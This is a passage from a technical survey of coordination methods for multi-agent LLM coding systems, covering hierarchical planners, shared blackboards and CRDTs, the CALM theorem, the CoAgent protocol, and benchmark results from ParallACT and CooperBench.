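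Both measures are averages over the three prompts, so they can't show whether a hierarchy helped any particular model. They also don't measure quality. Agents that keep to their own files rarely clash, but they may build the same thing twice or build parts that don't fit together.

### Plans that change during the work

An agent often finds out what a task involves only by doing it. It may trace a bug to a file outside its scope, or discover that two supposedly separate tasks depend on the same code. A plan can then hold the work back. Lin reports that some of Cursor's agents would not touch core code even when it needed to change.

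Cursor allowed such changes if the agent kept them small and left a comment explaining why it made them. Code that depended on the old version then failed to compile, and the agents working on that code could find the comment and adapt. This approach is more flexible, but it no longer guarantees that agents' scopes stay separate. It works best when a compiler or test can find everything the change has broken.

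Strict quality rules can also push agents out of their scopes. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, one small error could halt the whole system because many workers left their own tasks to try to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor then accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommended a final clean-up before release.

A fixed division can also send agents to the wrong places. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for security flaws in open-source software. Independent Mythos Preview agents, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A swarm of 45 agents that chose their own targets and talked on a shared forum found 266 using 27 million tokens, about three times as many per token. Within the core directories that the independent agents had to search, the two methods found similar numbers per token, but roughly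 half of the swarm's finds were outside those directories. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so a team could reasonably use both.

### The planner as a bottleneck

A central planner has to understand the whole project, and the team's results depend on its choices. In two of Geng and Neubig's runs on one library, the team passed 8.7% and then 34.3% of the tests. In the second run, the manager assigned an engineer to a file that many others needed. In the first, the manager assigned nobody to it, and the team did worse than a single agent, which passed 17.4%.

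Adding engineers doesn't help if the manager can't keep up. Geng and Neubig's team of agents scored higher on Commit0-Lite with four engineers than with two, but its score fell with eight, as delegation errors and merging work increased. Even with four, the team using Sonnet 4.5 took 2.3 times as long as a single agent and cost about four times as much. The engineers worked in parallel, but the manager merged their changes one at a time. Cursor had the same problem with an integrator agent that every change had to pass through, and eventually removed it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, sees the same pattern among people who run many agents, who become limited by how much they can manage, plan and review.

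Adding planners reduces the load on the first one, but the planners then have to coordinate. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes pairs of planners that unknowingly designed the same component in different ways, and others that knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor now has planners make the design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents, and ensure that no question is decided in more than one part of the plan.

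Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild the SQLite database from its manual. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, less than two hours in. One file accounted for 7,771 of them. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the database tests, which the agents had never seen.

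Cursor had also changed how it merged changes, reviewed code and split up large files, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better planning. Most of the fall in conflicts came from making far fewer commits (saved changes). The old system made about 68,000 commits, with roughly one conflict per commit. The new one made commits at about a seventieth of the old rate. If that rate held, it made some 1,900 commits in four hours, with at most about one conflict for every two commits. Lin regards the drop in commits as an improvement in itself, since many of the old system's commits appear to have been busywork.

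## Broadcasting shared state to every agent

A plan can't cover everything that agents discover or change as they work. Broadcasting shares these updates with every agent, so they can adjust before their work conflicts. It works well when agents only add information, but it can cause a livelock when they keep revising their own work in response to each other's changes.

### Blackboards, logs, merged documents and notifications

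A blackboard is a workspace that agents read and write instead of messaging each other. They add partial results, guesses and constraints to it, and each agent builds on what is there. Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, traces the idea to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from around 1980. *ARIADNE* (2026) uses a blackboard for language-model agents that write programs for coding competitions.

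In a shared log, agents add entries but never change old ones. A forum is a log split into threads, and Anthropic's swarm used one while looking for security flaws. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* describes a system with no manager agent, in which agents take tasks from a queue and add verified results to a shared record.

Agents can also edit their own copies of a document while software merges the copies automatically using data structures called conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs).

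A notification goes only to the agents that a change is likely to affect. *AECP* (2026) describes a protocol that shows an agent other agents' findings about a piece of code when it opens that code. With a shared log, by contrast, a finding helps only if the agent recognises that it is relevant when working on the code. The protocol also makes agents reread any revised agreement about how their code fits together before they can finish.

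### The cost of telling everyone

Suppose each of N agents makes one change per round and sends it to all the others. Each sends N − 1 messages, so a round takes N(N − 1) messages. That is 20 messages for five agents, 380 for twenty and 9,900 for a hundred.

With a shared log, N agents write only N entries per round, but each agent must still read the other N − 1. If an entry is 200 tokens long, twenty agents read a total of 76,000 tokens per round, and a hundred agents read almost two million. The entries also stay in each agent's context, so the model processes more text at every later step.

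Rereading the whole record costs even more. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), each agent receives the entire blackboard as its prompt and writes its output back. If every turn adds m tokens, an agent acting on turn t reads (t − 1)m tokens, and over T turns the total is:

```
m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = m × T(T − 1)/2
```

With 200 tokens per entry, 100 turns produce 20,000 tokens of text, but the agents read 990,000.

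Notifications use fewer resources than broadcasts because each change goes to only a few agents. The system needs a record of what each agent has read to choose which ones to notify, and it can still miss an agent that would have found the change useful to know about.

### When agents don't need to coordinate

Agents can safely act on incomplete news if later news can't prove them wrong. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain a theorem that makes this precise. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program P is monotonic if extra input never removes anything from its output:

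```
if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)
```

The CALM theorem states that a program can produce consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its output but never invalidate any of it. Results are consistent if the final output doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. Coordination means checking with the other agents that nothing more is coming, so ordinary messages that carry information don't count.

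If a program is monotonic, each agent can publish conclusions as soon as it reaches them, because they will still hold when the rest of the information arrives. Once every agent has received everything, they will all have reached the same conclusions. If a program isn't monotonic, some conclusion follows from one set of information but not from a larger set that contains it. An agent that has only the smaller set can't tell whether the rest exists, so it has to ask the others or risk being wrong.

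Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate this with two similar problems. In the first, several machines each hold part of a wait-for graph and send their arrows to one another. A machine that finds a loop can declare a deadlock immediately, because more arrows may reveal other loops but can't break this one. This assumes that no agent gives up waiting, which would remove an arrow. In the second, machines need to free memory that no part of a program can reach. A machine that finds no path to an object can't safely delete it, because another machine may have a record of one.

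The same difference applies to coding agents. An agent that finds a call to a function can tell every other agent that the function is in use. But before an agent can conclude that a function is unused, it has to hear from every agent that might be adding a call to it.

Overwriting a value isn't monotonic, since "x is 8" stops being true when x becomes 4. But designers can sometimes record a deletion as an addition. Amazon's shopping cart keeps one growing set of added items and another of removed items, so servers can receive the changes in any order. Checkout still needs coordination, because a removal that arrives late could leave the customer paying for an unwanted item. In a later design that Hellerstein and Alvaro describe, the checkout message lists all earlier changes, and each server waits until it has processed them before it processes the checkout.

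*Complete CALM* (2026) points out that earlier CALM results show only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere, not what kind or where. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half of the theorem can fail when machines broadcast in synchronised rounds. At the end of such a round, each machine is guaranteed to have received everything sent so far, but it has had to wait for the slowest machine.

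The share of agents' work that is monotonic is uncertain. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) estimates that 42% of 13,417 occupational tasks would be monotonic if several agents divided them up, but a language model classified the tasks. Monotonic work can also be inefficient, since two agents that only add information may both add the same thing.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, uses the theorem to explain an experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried. Their agents planned trips using an append-only notebook while another agent directed the discussion. They met the requirements on 25% of trips, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. The notebook reduced invented details by 18%, and the directing agent reduced errors by a further 13.5% in the areas it targeted. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no locks because nobody removed anything from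 it. That is true of the notebook, but a new entry about a hotel's price can still rule out a travel plan that had seemed within budget.

### Documents that merge automatically

The simplest CRDT is a set that can only grow. Each agent adds items to its own copy, and merging two copies means taking every item that appears in either. Neither the order of merging nor receiving the same update twice affects the result. Text needs more bookkeeping. One common method gives every character a permanent identifier and marks deleted characters instead of removing them, so software can place everyone's edits in the same order. *A Conflict-Free Replicated JSON Datatype* (2016) proves that two copies of a structured document are identical once they have processed the same operations, even in different orders.

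Laddad, Cheung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Keep CALM and CRDT On* that this guarantee doesn't cover what an agent reads before all the updates arrive. Some early reads are still safe. *The Free Termination Property of Queries Over Time* (2025) discusses threshold queries, whose answer can't change once it is yes. For example, if approvals can't be withdrawn, an agent that sees three knows there are at least three, but an agent that sees only two can't know whether a third is on its way.

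Copies of the shared state can also match and still be wrong. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) describe two agents that insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place in a file. The CRDT keeps both, and the program no longer compiles. A CRDT also cannot settle every disagreement by combining the changes, because some changes, like the price rise and the halving in the earlier example, give different results in different orders. Lyu and colleagues argue that the same is true of most business rules.

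### CodeCRDT's six tasks

Pugachev built CodeCRDT to test whether agents could coordinate just by watching a shared document that merges their edits. One agent writes the outline of a web app with placeholders, and up to five others fill them in. To claim a placeholder, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks whether its name is still there. If two agents write their names, the merging rule keeps one. The wait is only as long as the median update takes to arrive, so if an update is slow, two agents could both conclude that they had claimed the placeholder.

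Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents built six small apps 50 times each in parallel and 50 times one after another, making 600 trials.

| App | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
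| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Working in parallel was 13.1% slower overall. The three apps that took longer also had much more code, and Pugachev points out that the agents took less time per character on five of the six apps. But a user has to wait for the whole app, and poor coordination may have caused the extra length, since an agent that can't rely on what its neighbours will write may add its own version. The study can't separate this from other causes, such as useful extra features.

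No edits were lost, but the merged code sometimes contained duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Pugachev puts the rate of such conflicts at 5% to 10%, from inspecting 60 runs. The same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5% to 10%, so none of these figures is reliable. The study also didn't compare merged documents with locks or separate copies.

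### Claims that the system can refuse

Announcing a claim to everyone doesn't ensure that only one agent makes it. If N agents each pick a file at random from K files, the chance that at least two pick the same one is:

```
1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)
```

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% with two agents and 81% with four. Copies of one model are likely to clash more often than this.

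Cho and Lee's AgentRoom lets agents claim files, post messages and see what the others are doing, while a CRDT merges their edits. The system rejects a claim on a file that another agent has already claimed. This works like a lock, except that agents can still write to files they haven't claimed.

Cho and Lee compared refusable claims with claims posted as ordinary messages. In one of the two runs with messages, both agents announced their claims at once, neither noticed the clash, and the result passed no tests. All seven runs with refusable claims succeeded. This is very little evidence that refusable claims work better, because if the one failure was equally likely to occur in any of the nine runs, it would fall among the two message runs 22% of the time. Simultaneous claims are still a plausible explanation for the failure, since DPBench's philosophers had the same trouble when they sent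 a message along with their move.

Cho and Lee also tested six arrangements on a different task, a financial ledger of at least 15 files. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code, and another copy of the model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three phases in sequence | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents apart, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
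| Two agents, merged files | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with AgentRoom's tools | 0.669 | 14 |

Having agents work separately and combining their work afterwards did worse than using one agent, partly because one agent's main file silently replaced the other's. The full system clearly beat separate work, but its lead over merged files with instructions was about one standard error, so the study doesn't establish how much the claims and messages contributed.

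The most consistent benefit of running two agents in AgentRoom was that they gave up early less often. Across several models and tasks, a single agent left little more than a stub in 31% of 131 runs, compared with 5% of 94 runs for two agents. Two agents also use about twice as much computation as one in the same time.

The average score fell from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. The number of messages grew faster than the number of agents, but Cho and Lee didn't test whether the messages caused the decline.

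### How a broadcast can go on forever

Notifying only the agents that a change affects reduces the number of messages but can still lead to livelock. Lyu and colleagues show this with two tasks. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Both values start at 8.

If the agents work one at a time, there is no problem. If A goes first, x becomes 4 and then y becomes 2. If B goes first, y becomes 4 and x becomes 2. Now suppose they work at the same time, and each hears about the other's write and corrects its own.

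| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| Both write | 4 | 4 |
| Both correct | 2 | 2 |
| Both correct again | 1 | 1 |
| Both correct again | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After n rounds, both values are 8/2ⁿ. This is never zero, so each correction changes a value and makes the other agent's result wrong again. A real computer would eventually round the values down to zero and stop, but neither order of working gives zero. Each agent does its own task correctly throughout. The problem occurs because each agent's changes make the other start again.

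Putting the agents in a fixed order solves this. If A comes before B, the system sends B updates about A's writes but doesn't send A updates about B's.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start: both agents read 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A sets x to half of 8 | 4 | 8 |
| B sets y to half of 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B learns that x is 4 and corrects y | 4 | 2 |

The values end at 4 and 2, just as if A had finished before B started. With more agents, the first in the order never has to correct anything, so it finishes. The second can be affected only by the first, so it finishes too, and so on. There are also at most N(N − 1)/2 sender-receiver pairs, half as many as when every agent notifies every other.

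One-way notifications aren't quite enough. If A had read y after B changed it to 4, A would have set x to 2 and B would then have set y to 1. The agents would stop, but at values they couldn't have reached by working one at a time, in any order. A therefore has to see y as 8 even after B has changed it.

### CoAgent's protocol

Lyu and colleagues built these rules into CoAgent, software that sits between agents and the systems they act on:

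1. Each agent gets a rank when it starts. The final result should match what the agents would have produced by working one at a time in this order.
2. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by earlier-ranked agents but not by later-ranked ones. For files, CoAgent keeps a copy after each change. For a list of running programs, it can save the list after each change. If neither is possible, it temporarily undoes the later-ranked agents' changes while the agent reads.
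3. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent tells the later-ranked agent before its next step.
4. The notified agent decides whether the news affects its plan. If so, it corrects only the actions that depended on the old value. An agent that had finished may have to start working again.
5. If a write arrives after one by a later-ranked agent, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked write, applies the earlier-ranked one and then reapplies the other.

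Suppose a price is $100. Agent A, which ranks first, has to raise it by $10, and agent B has to halve it. B acts before A and changes the price to $50. When A's change arrives, CoAgent restores the price to $100, applies A's change to get $110, and then halves that to get $55. If B's task were to set the price to $50 whatever it was before, CoAgent would leave it at $50 and only record A's change.

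CoAgent must prepare to undo a write before making it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. If an agent attempts an irreversible action, such as sending an email, CoAgent refuses it until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, then tells the agent it can go ahead. The last-ranked agent may therefore have to wait for all the others.

The guarantee applies only once all the agents have finished and no notifications are waiting. It also rests on three assumptions about the agents:

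- Each agent would complete its task if it worked alone, and the tasks make sense in any order. If B needs something that A has yet to create, an order with B first would fail, and CoAgent doesn't treat that as a coordination problem.
- Agents act only through tools that declare everything they read and change, and they deal with each notification before their next action.
- A notified agent correctly judges whether the change matters and corrects exactly the actions it affects.

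Software can enforce most of the second assumption if the declarations are accurate. The third depends on the language model's judgement, and if the model misjudges, the result can be wrong without any warning.

### CoAgent's ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from an office-work benchmark and five from a benchmark for repairing computer clusters. For each task, they wrote a second one designed to clash with it, then ran every pair ten times with agents using DeepSeek v4 flash. The speeds and token use are relative to the same agents working one after another.

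| Method | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 5% below working in turn, 1.15 times the tokens |

CoAgent was therefore almost as fast as no coordination and almost as reliable as working in turn. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The true rate is plausibly between about 2% and 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes but didn't test this.

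In the server-cluster clash described earlier, agent B copied a faulty image while agent A was repairing it. Running the agents one at a time took 50.2 seconds. Locks took 53.1 seconds because the agents deadlocked and B had to start over, and version checks took 63.7 seconds because they rejected all of B's work. CoAgent notified B that the image had changed, B fixed its copy with a single command, and the run took 32.8 seconds. The run without coordination was one second shorter but left the faulty copy in place.

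These results show that notifications can work where locks and version checks do badly, but they cover only two agents working on tasks chosen to conflict. A larger group would produce more notifications and might have to undo longer chains of writes. Agents whose tasks rarely overlap would gain less by switching from version checks to notifications, since few of their writes would fail under version checks.

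CoAgent also needs a suitable tool for every action, because it can't tell what an ordinary shell command will read or change. A separate agent builds these tools on request and may inspect the target system but not alter it. In a test on 71 cluster tasks with DeepSeek v4 pro, it built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. Agents using these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a plain shell, in 20% less time and at 14% lower cost. Lyu and colleagues think the tools helped by giving agents hints about what to check. The test did not measure how well CoAgent handles clashes.

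### Listening while working

Agents that have to stop work to check for messages may get important news too late. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that answered 124 difficult questions about large codebases. The agents divided each question, worked on their parts and reviewed the results together. In one version, they shared nothing between dividing the question and reviewing the results. In the other, each agent posted discoveries as it made them and ran a small background program that waited for messages mentioning that agent and showed them at its next step.

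Letting agents listen while they worked raised the share of questions answered fully from 51.6% to 62.1%, and the cost per question rose from $15.59 to $19.45. A single agent scored 32.3% for $2.96, and the best of six single-agent attempts scored only 37.9%, so the improvement didn't come just from spending more.

One question required evidence that the software didn't record by default. Without live messages, one agent tried to turn on recording, failed and told nobody, while another found the right setting but never suggested using it. With live messages, an agent turned recording on and shared the results, and the team's score on that question rose from 11 of 16 required facts to all 16.

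Ren and colleagues suspect that some messages also drew agents away from promising evidence. Across all the questions, the version with live messages found 47 required facts that the other version missed, but it missed 23 that the other version found.

The agents weren't allowed to change source files, so they were mostly adding information. The CALM theorem suggests that sharing is safe for this kind of work, but the results may not carry over to agents that edit the same code.

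*CoAct* describes a system in which agents search and calculate freely and post short messages to a shared memory, but decide together before any of them takes an action that changes shared state. The system did better than a single agent, agents working separately and agents in free discussion on four kinds of task, though adding agents beyond a small team didn't always help.

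## Exchanging messages and agreeing before acting

Broadcasting shows agents that their plans overlap, but each still decides alone what to do about it. In a negotiation, one agent makes a proposal, another accepts, rejects or amends it, and both then act on what they agreed. Language models hold such conversations easily. However, tests on coding tasks give little support to the claim in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, that LLM agents can avoid conflict without a formal protocol because they infer the need to do so from the conversation.

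### Announcements, bids and shared plans

The simplest message is an announcement, such as "I'm editing `billing.py`". It prevents a clash only if the other agent reads it in time and gives way. In DPBench, agents playing the dining philosophers gained nothing from announcing a move as they made it.

The contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980, uses bids to assign work:

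1. An agent that has a task to hand out, the manager, announces it to the others.
2. Each agent that could do the task estimates its cost and sends a bid.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder.
4. The winner does the work and reports back. It can also split the task and become the manager for the parts.

Assigning a task among n possible bidders takes up to n announcements, n bids and one award, or up to 41 messages for 20 bidders. Awarding tasks one at a time can also waste effort. Suppose robot R needs two minutes for delivery X and three for delivery Y, while robot S needs four for X and ten for Y. If the manager offers X first, R wins it and S has to take Y, for a total of 12 minutes of work. Giving X to S and Y to R would take seven. The manager could avoid this waste by collecting bids on both deliveries before awarding either.

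Bidding gives every task one owner, but two winners may still need the same file. Partial global planning, which Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser developed in the 1980s, looks for overlaps between plans:

1. Each agent plans its own work and sends others a summary of the main steps, their order and their expected timing.
2. An agent that receives a summary compares it with its own plan, looking for duplicated work and for results that one agent needs from another.
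3. It combines the related parts into a partial global plan and reorders its own steps to fit.
4. If its work changes significantly, it sends an update, and the others revise their plans.

Two sensor stations might track a vehicle that is about to cross from the first station's area into the second's. The first station can analyse its data from the border early, so the second knows where to look. As *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* points out, such agents have no inherent conflict, and planning mostly means avoiding redundant or distracting work. Agents with conflicting goals have to choose between joint plans that favour different agents. The paper's frameworks include flipping a coin to choose between two plans.

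Agents also have to commit to a proposal before acting on it. In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, a proposed action remains an option until both agents accept it, explicitly or implicitly. Implicit acceptance is risky between software agents, because an agent that accepts silently looks the same as one that hasn't read the message.

Agents don't need to agree on everything. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers teams of robots, suggests that robots focus on agreeing about near-term actions that depend closely on each other and decide the rest individually. Two robots at a narrow passage have to agree on which goes first, but not on their routes beyond it. If one robot then departs from the agreement, every robot whose plans depend on it needs to know.

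### What the message standards carry

Two widely used standards help agents exchange this kind of information. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other, including agents from different companies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises four things:

- An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history.
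- A message contains text, data or links.
- An artifact is what the task produced.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. It carries descriptions of the available tools, the agent's requests and the results. Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* reports that the July 2026 version of MCP added an extension for long-running tasks.

Neither standard specifies which agent yields when two want to change the same function. A2A messages can carry a proposal and its acceptance, but the agents have to produce both and keep to what they agreed. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that agents can work together without sharing their internal plans. This makes it easier for companies to connect their agents, but an agent may learn of a conflicting plan only by asking.

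### How ParallACT tests coordination

Mediratta and colleagues used ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of coding tasks, to test whether conversation between agents prevents clashes. The first task in each pair comes from a real issue in an open-source project, and the second is a separate request that affects the same code. They created 27 pairs by hand and had GPT-5.6 Sol generate the other 128, which they checked. Each agent gets one task and its own copy of the project.

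In the 85 contradictory pairs, both tasks require changes to the same code. One pair concerns a function that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first task tightens the rules, for example by rejecting `True` as a name. The second adds an option to accept dotted names such as `foo.bar`. One function can do both, but stacking or merging two separate solutions fails even when each is correct.

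In the 70 complementary pairs, one piece of code relies on the other. For example, one agent writes code that identifies a network switch, and the other agent's code uses that identification to choose the right software labels. Even if each piece is sensible on its own, the two may not fit together if the agents choose different names or formats.

Mediratta and colleagues tested seven combinations of a model and the coding software that runs it. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Three open-weight models each ran in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on all 155 pairs.

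In one condition, parallel agents did not know that another agent existed, and in another they knew but could not contact it. Agents with a message channel either could use it freely or had instructions to synchronise by sharing their plans before starting, reporting each significant change and checking their assumptions at the end. The channel was either a shared file or Redis, a data store in which each agent had an inbox. In the last condition, each agent also received the full text of its partner's task.

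The table gives joint success for Opus 4.8. Token cost is relative to one agent that does both tasks.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Lead agent with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One hand-off | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
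| Parallel, unaware | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Messages, shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Synchronised, shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Messages, Redis | 30% | 1.61 | 69% | 1.32 |
| Synchronised, Redis | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, partner's task disclosed | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

### How much talking helped

Unaware agents did significantly worse than a single agent on both kinds of task. On contradictory tasks, their individual work was rarely the main problem. When Mediratta and colleagues let each agent check its code against the tests for its own task, each passed in 98% of runs, but joint success was only 38%.

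Telling Opus 4.8 agents about each other made no significant difference. Among the forms of messaging without disclosure, the researchers report only synchronising over Redis as significantly better than no awareness, and only on contradictory tasks (p = 0.039). This result narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold. The p-value is consistent with ten pairs that only the synchronised agents solved and two that only the unaware agents solved. A split of 11 to three would have given the same gain but missed the threshold. The researchers also made 18 comparisons on these tasks, so about one would pass by chance even if all the arrangements were equally good. On complementary tasks, the rise from 57% to 77% was not significant, but a sample of 35 pairs could easily miss a real effect.

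The open-weight models provide more data and suggest that messages do help a little. The table gives their average joint success.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 60% | 72% |
| One hand-off | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware | 19% | 58% |
| Messages, shared file | 24% | 66% |
| Synchronised, shared file | 27% | 64% |
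| Synchronised, Redis | 28% | 64% |
| Messages, partner's task disclosed | 48% | 71% |

Across these six configurations combined, messages and synchronising through a shared file each significantly beat awareness alone. The analysis counts each pair of tasks up to six times, so it probably overstates the certainty of this result. On contradictory tasks, messages raised token use by about a third and synchronising by about half.

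Disclosing the partner's task helped much more. On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 agents with disclosure reached 56%, significantly better than the 32% for synchronising over Redis and not significantly worse than a single agent. But Mediratta and colleagues also told these agents that both sets of changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards, and let them wait up to 90 seconds for a message. The ordinary messaging prompts mentioned only another agent with "a related requirement". Some of the gain may come from the clearer goal or the option to wait.

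### Hand-offs and merging

In a hand-off, one agent finishes its task and the other starts from the edited code. On contradictory tasks, hand-offs raised Opus 4.8's joint success from 16% to 54% while using about the same number of tokens as two unaware agents. Agents that knew each other's tasks and exchanged messages did about as well as a hand-off but used 2.3 times as many tokens.

However, agents that hand off work to each other don't work in parallel, and Mediratta and colleagues measured token use but not time. They also consider taking turns impractical for hundreds of agents. The order of turns can matter too. On contradictory tasks, the open-weight models averaged 60% when the agent with the original issue went first and 46% when it went second.

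The second agent sometimes undoes the first one's work. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 agents removed at least half of the lines their predecessor had just added. The joint success rate was 26% in runs with such an overwrite and 55% in the others. Giving both agents a second turn did not significantly improve the results and raised the cost.

Mediratta and colleagues found that overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when agents could see the history of edits. They had expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work. In 39% of the four-turn runs with the history, and 15% of those without it, one agent removed lines that the other had added and the other put them back on its next turn. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated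 the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. A hand-off message should therefore explain what the earlier changes were for, not just who made them.

Better merging recovered few of the failures. Mediratta and colleagues combined parallel changes in three ways: applying both sets of edits, using Git's merge, and asking a small language model to resolve the conflicts. They counted a pair as solved if any of the results passed. On contradictory tasks, unaware Opus 4.8 agents succeeded 10%, 14% and 16% of the time with the three methods, while agents that synchronised over Redis succeeded 22%, 22% and 32% of the time. With the open-weight models, merging with the small language model instead of Git raised unaware agents' success from 9% to 19%, still far below the 60% for a hand-off.

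In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Git reported a conflict in nearly all of these cases. On complementary tasks, in 53% of failures the agents' code merged without a conflict but used different names, function signatures or data formats.

### Messages that arrive too late

Mediratta and colleagues examined the message logs of the Opus 4.8 agents. Most agents sent a message before their first edit, and both agents sent messages in 94% of runs. But agents never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21% to 23% before their first edit. They checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work.

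Between 27% and 29% of messages arrived after the recipient had finished and could no longer read them, which probably explains most of the unread messages. The agents didn't seem unwilling to reply, and the problem might have been solved if senders had written earlier or recipients had finished later.

Prompts that ask agents to wait or check at a certain time may not work well, since language models are poor at tracking time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes simulated negotiations with a time limit. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 32% of negotiations when each turn showed the remaining time, but in 4% when they were given only the overall limit. When the limit was a number of turns, the models reached a deal at least 95% of the time. Linking messages to steps in the work is probably safer, such as requiring an agent to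 read its inbox before its first edit.

### Agreements that still fail

Opus 4.8 agents usually discussed the code that their two tasks shared. They did so in 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary ones, and reached a concrete agreement in 59% and 74%, respectively. These figures exclude runs with disclosed tasks. A language model labelled the conversations, and its labels matched a researcher's for 90% of a sample of 30.

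On contradictory tasks, runs with an agreement succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 24% without one. Even with an agreement, 61% of runs ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. This implies that agreements without a merge conflict succeeded about 63% of the time:

```
(0.36 − 0.61 × 0.19) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 0.63
```

Agreeing on what the code should do was often not enough. Some pairs of agents agreed on a correct design and then both wrote it, with different variable names, quotation marks or import order. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code.

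Naming an owner for the contested code deals with many of these problems. When Opus 4.8 agents knew each other's tasks, they named an owner in 85% of their conversations on contradictory tasks. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one.

The second figure comes from only about seven of 48 runs, two of which succeeded. If ownership had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 12% of the time. Agents may also find it easier to name an owner when the tasks are easier to combine. The fall in merge conflicts is better evidence, although the prompt for these runs differed in other ways.

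In 15% of the conversations with disclosed tasks, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew. This avoids a clash but loses the benefit of having two agents.

### CooperBench's three kinds of failure

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that knew from the start that they were working together. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents work in separate copies of the same project and add different features. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions conflict when merged. Agents can send messages at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt.

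With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to build both features. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

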